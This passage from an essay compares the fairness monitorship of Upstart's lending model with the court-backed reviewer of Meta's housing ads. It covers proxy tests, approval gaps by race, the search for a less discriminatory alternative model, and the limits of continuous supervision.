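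The monitor first tested whether any single variable in the model was a close proxy for race or another protected trait, and found none. But the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) pointed out that such a test can't rule out proxies formed by several variables together. For instance, a person's college and hometown may together reveal a lot about their race even if neither does alone.

The monitor then compared outcomes and found no disparities in loan prices, but black applicants were less likely to be approved, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024). In National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called the approval gap an industry-wide problem caused by decades of racial inequality that also affects credit scores. This history may explain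 the gap, but it doesn't show that Upstart needed this particular model.

So the monitor looked for a less discriminatory alternative that would still serve the business reasonably well. By September 2022, it had identified a model that would probably have qualified. But Relman Colfax explains that Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor could no longer recommend that replacement. It instead asked Upstart to apply the same search to its current model and future versions.

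### How much accuracy is a smaller gap worth?

The final disagreement was about when an alternative performs well enough. Relman Colfax recommended accounting for the uncertainty in how any model will perform. Upstart replied that the monitor's alternative would make its models unacceptably inaccurate.

Suppose 8.0% of loans default under a lender's current model and 8.2% under an alternative that approves noticeably more black applicants. The difference has a margin of error of 0.4 points. A monitor can reasonably call the two models comparable, because the data don't show that the alternative is worse. But for a lender with a billion dollars in loans, the best estimate is $2 million in extra losses, if it recovers nothing from defaults. As in fairness tests, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the models are equivalent. A better rule would set the acceptable loss in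 advance and require enough data to tell whether the alternative stays within it.

Upstart offered its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce the approval gap. The monitor didn't validate this claim, and the parties reached an impasse, according to the announcement on Upstart's investor website. Relman Colfax (2024) still believed that the monitor's alternative would probably have been viable. Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, but this one was the most likely to change who got a loan.

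### Comparing the two

| | Meta | Upstart |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel change | A court order, numerical targets and the threat of a lawsuit | Recommendations, which the company could refuse |
| Access | Totals for each ad, plus tests on invented data | Enough to test variables and build alternative models |
| Cost of a smaller gap | Advertisers paid more and reached fewer people | Possibly more defaults, which Upstart refused to risk |
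| Publicity | Targets, results and reviewer's reports, but no figures on advertisers' costs | Four public reports, including the disagreement |

Meta's reviewer had legal backing but saw little of the system. The settlement set a numerical target, which made compliance easy to judge, but Meta could meet it without helping more people find homes. Upstart's monitor saw much more of the company's system and could consider the whole trade-off between fairness and accuracy. However, it couldn't insist on its most important recommendation, and nobody had the authority to decide how to make the trade-off.

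A one-time certificate would not have suited either system, because every housing ad has a different audience and Upstart replaced its model in the middle of an analysis. Continuous supervision addressed both problems, since Meta's system measures each ad separately and the monitor could reuse its methods on Upstart's next model. Like a good certificate, it still required a sensible criterion, a tolerance and an examiner with access to the evidence, among other things.

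Two cases can't show how often supervision works. Both companies agreed to it under outside pressure and were large enough to afford it, and nobody tracked similar unsupervised companies for comparison. Imana and colleagues' paired ads come closest to a controlled test, but they measured only what Meta's software did, so they can't show whether a court and a reviewer would get the same result from another company.
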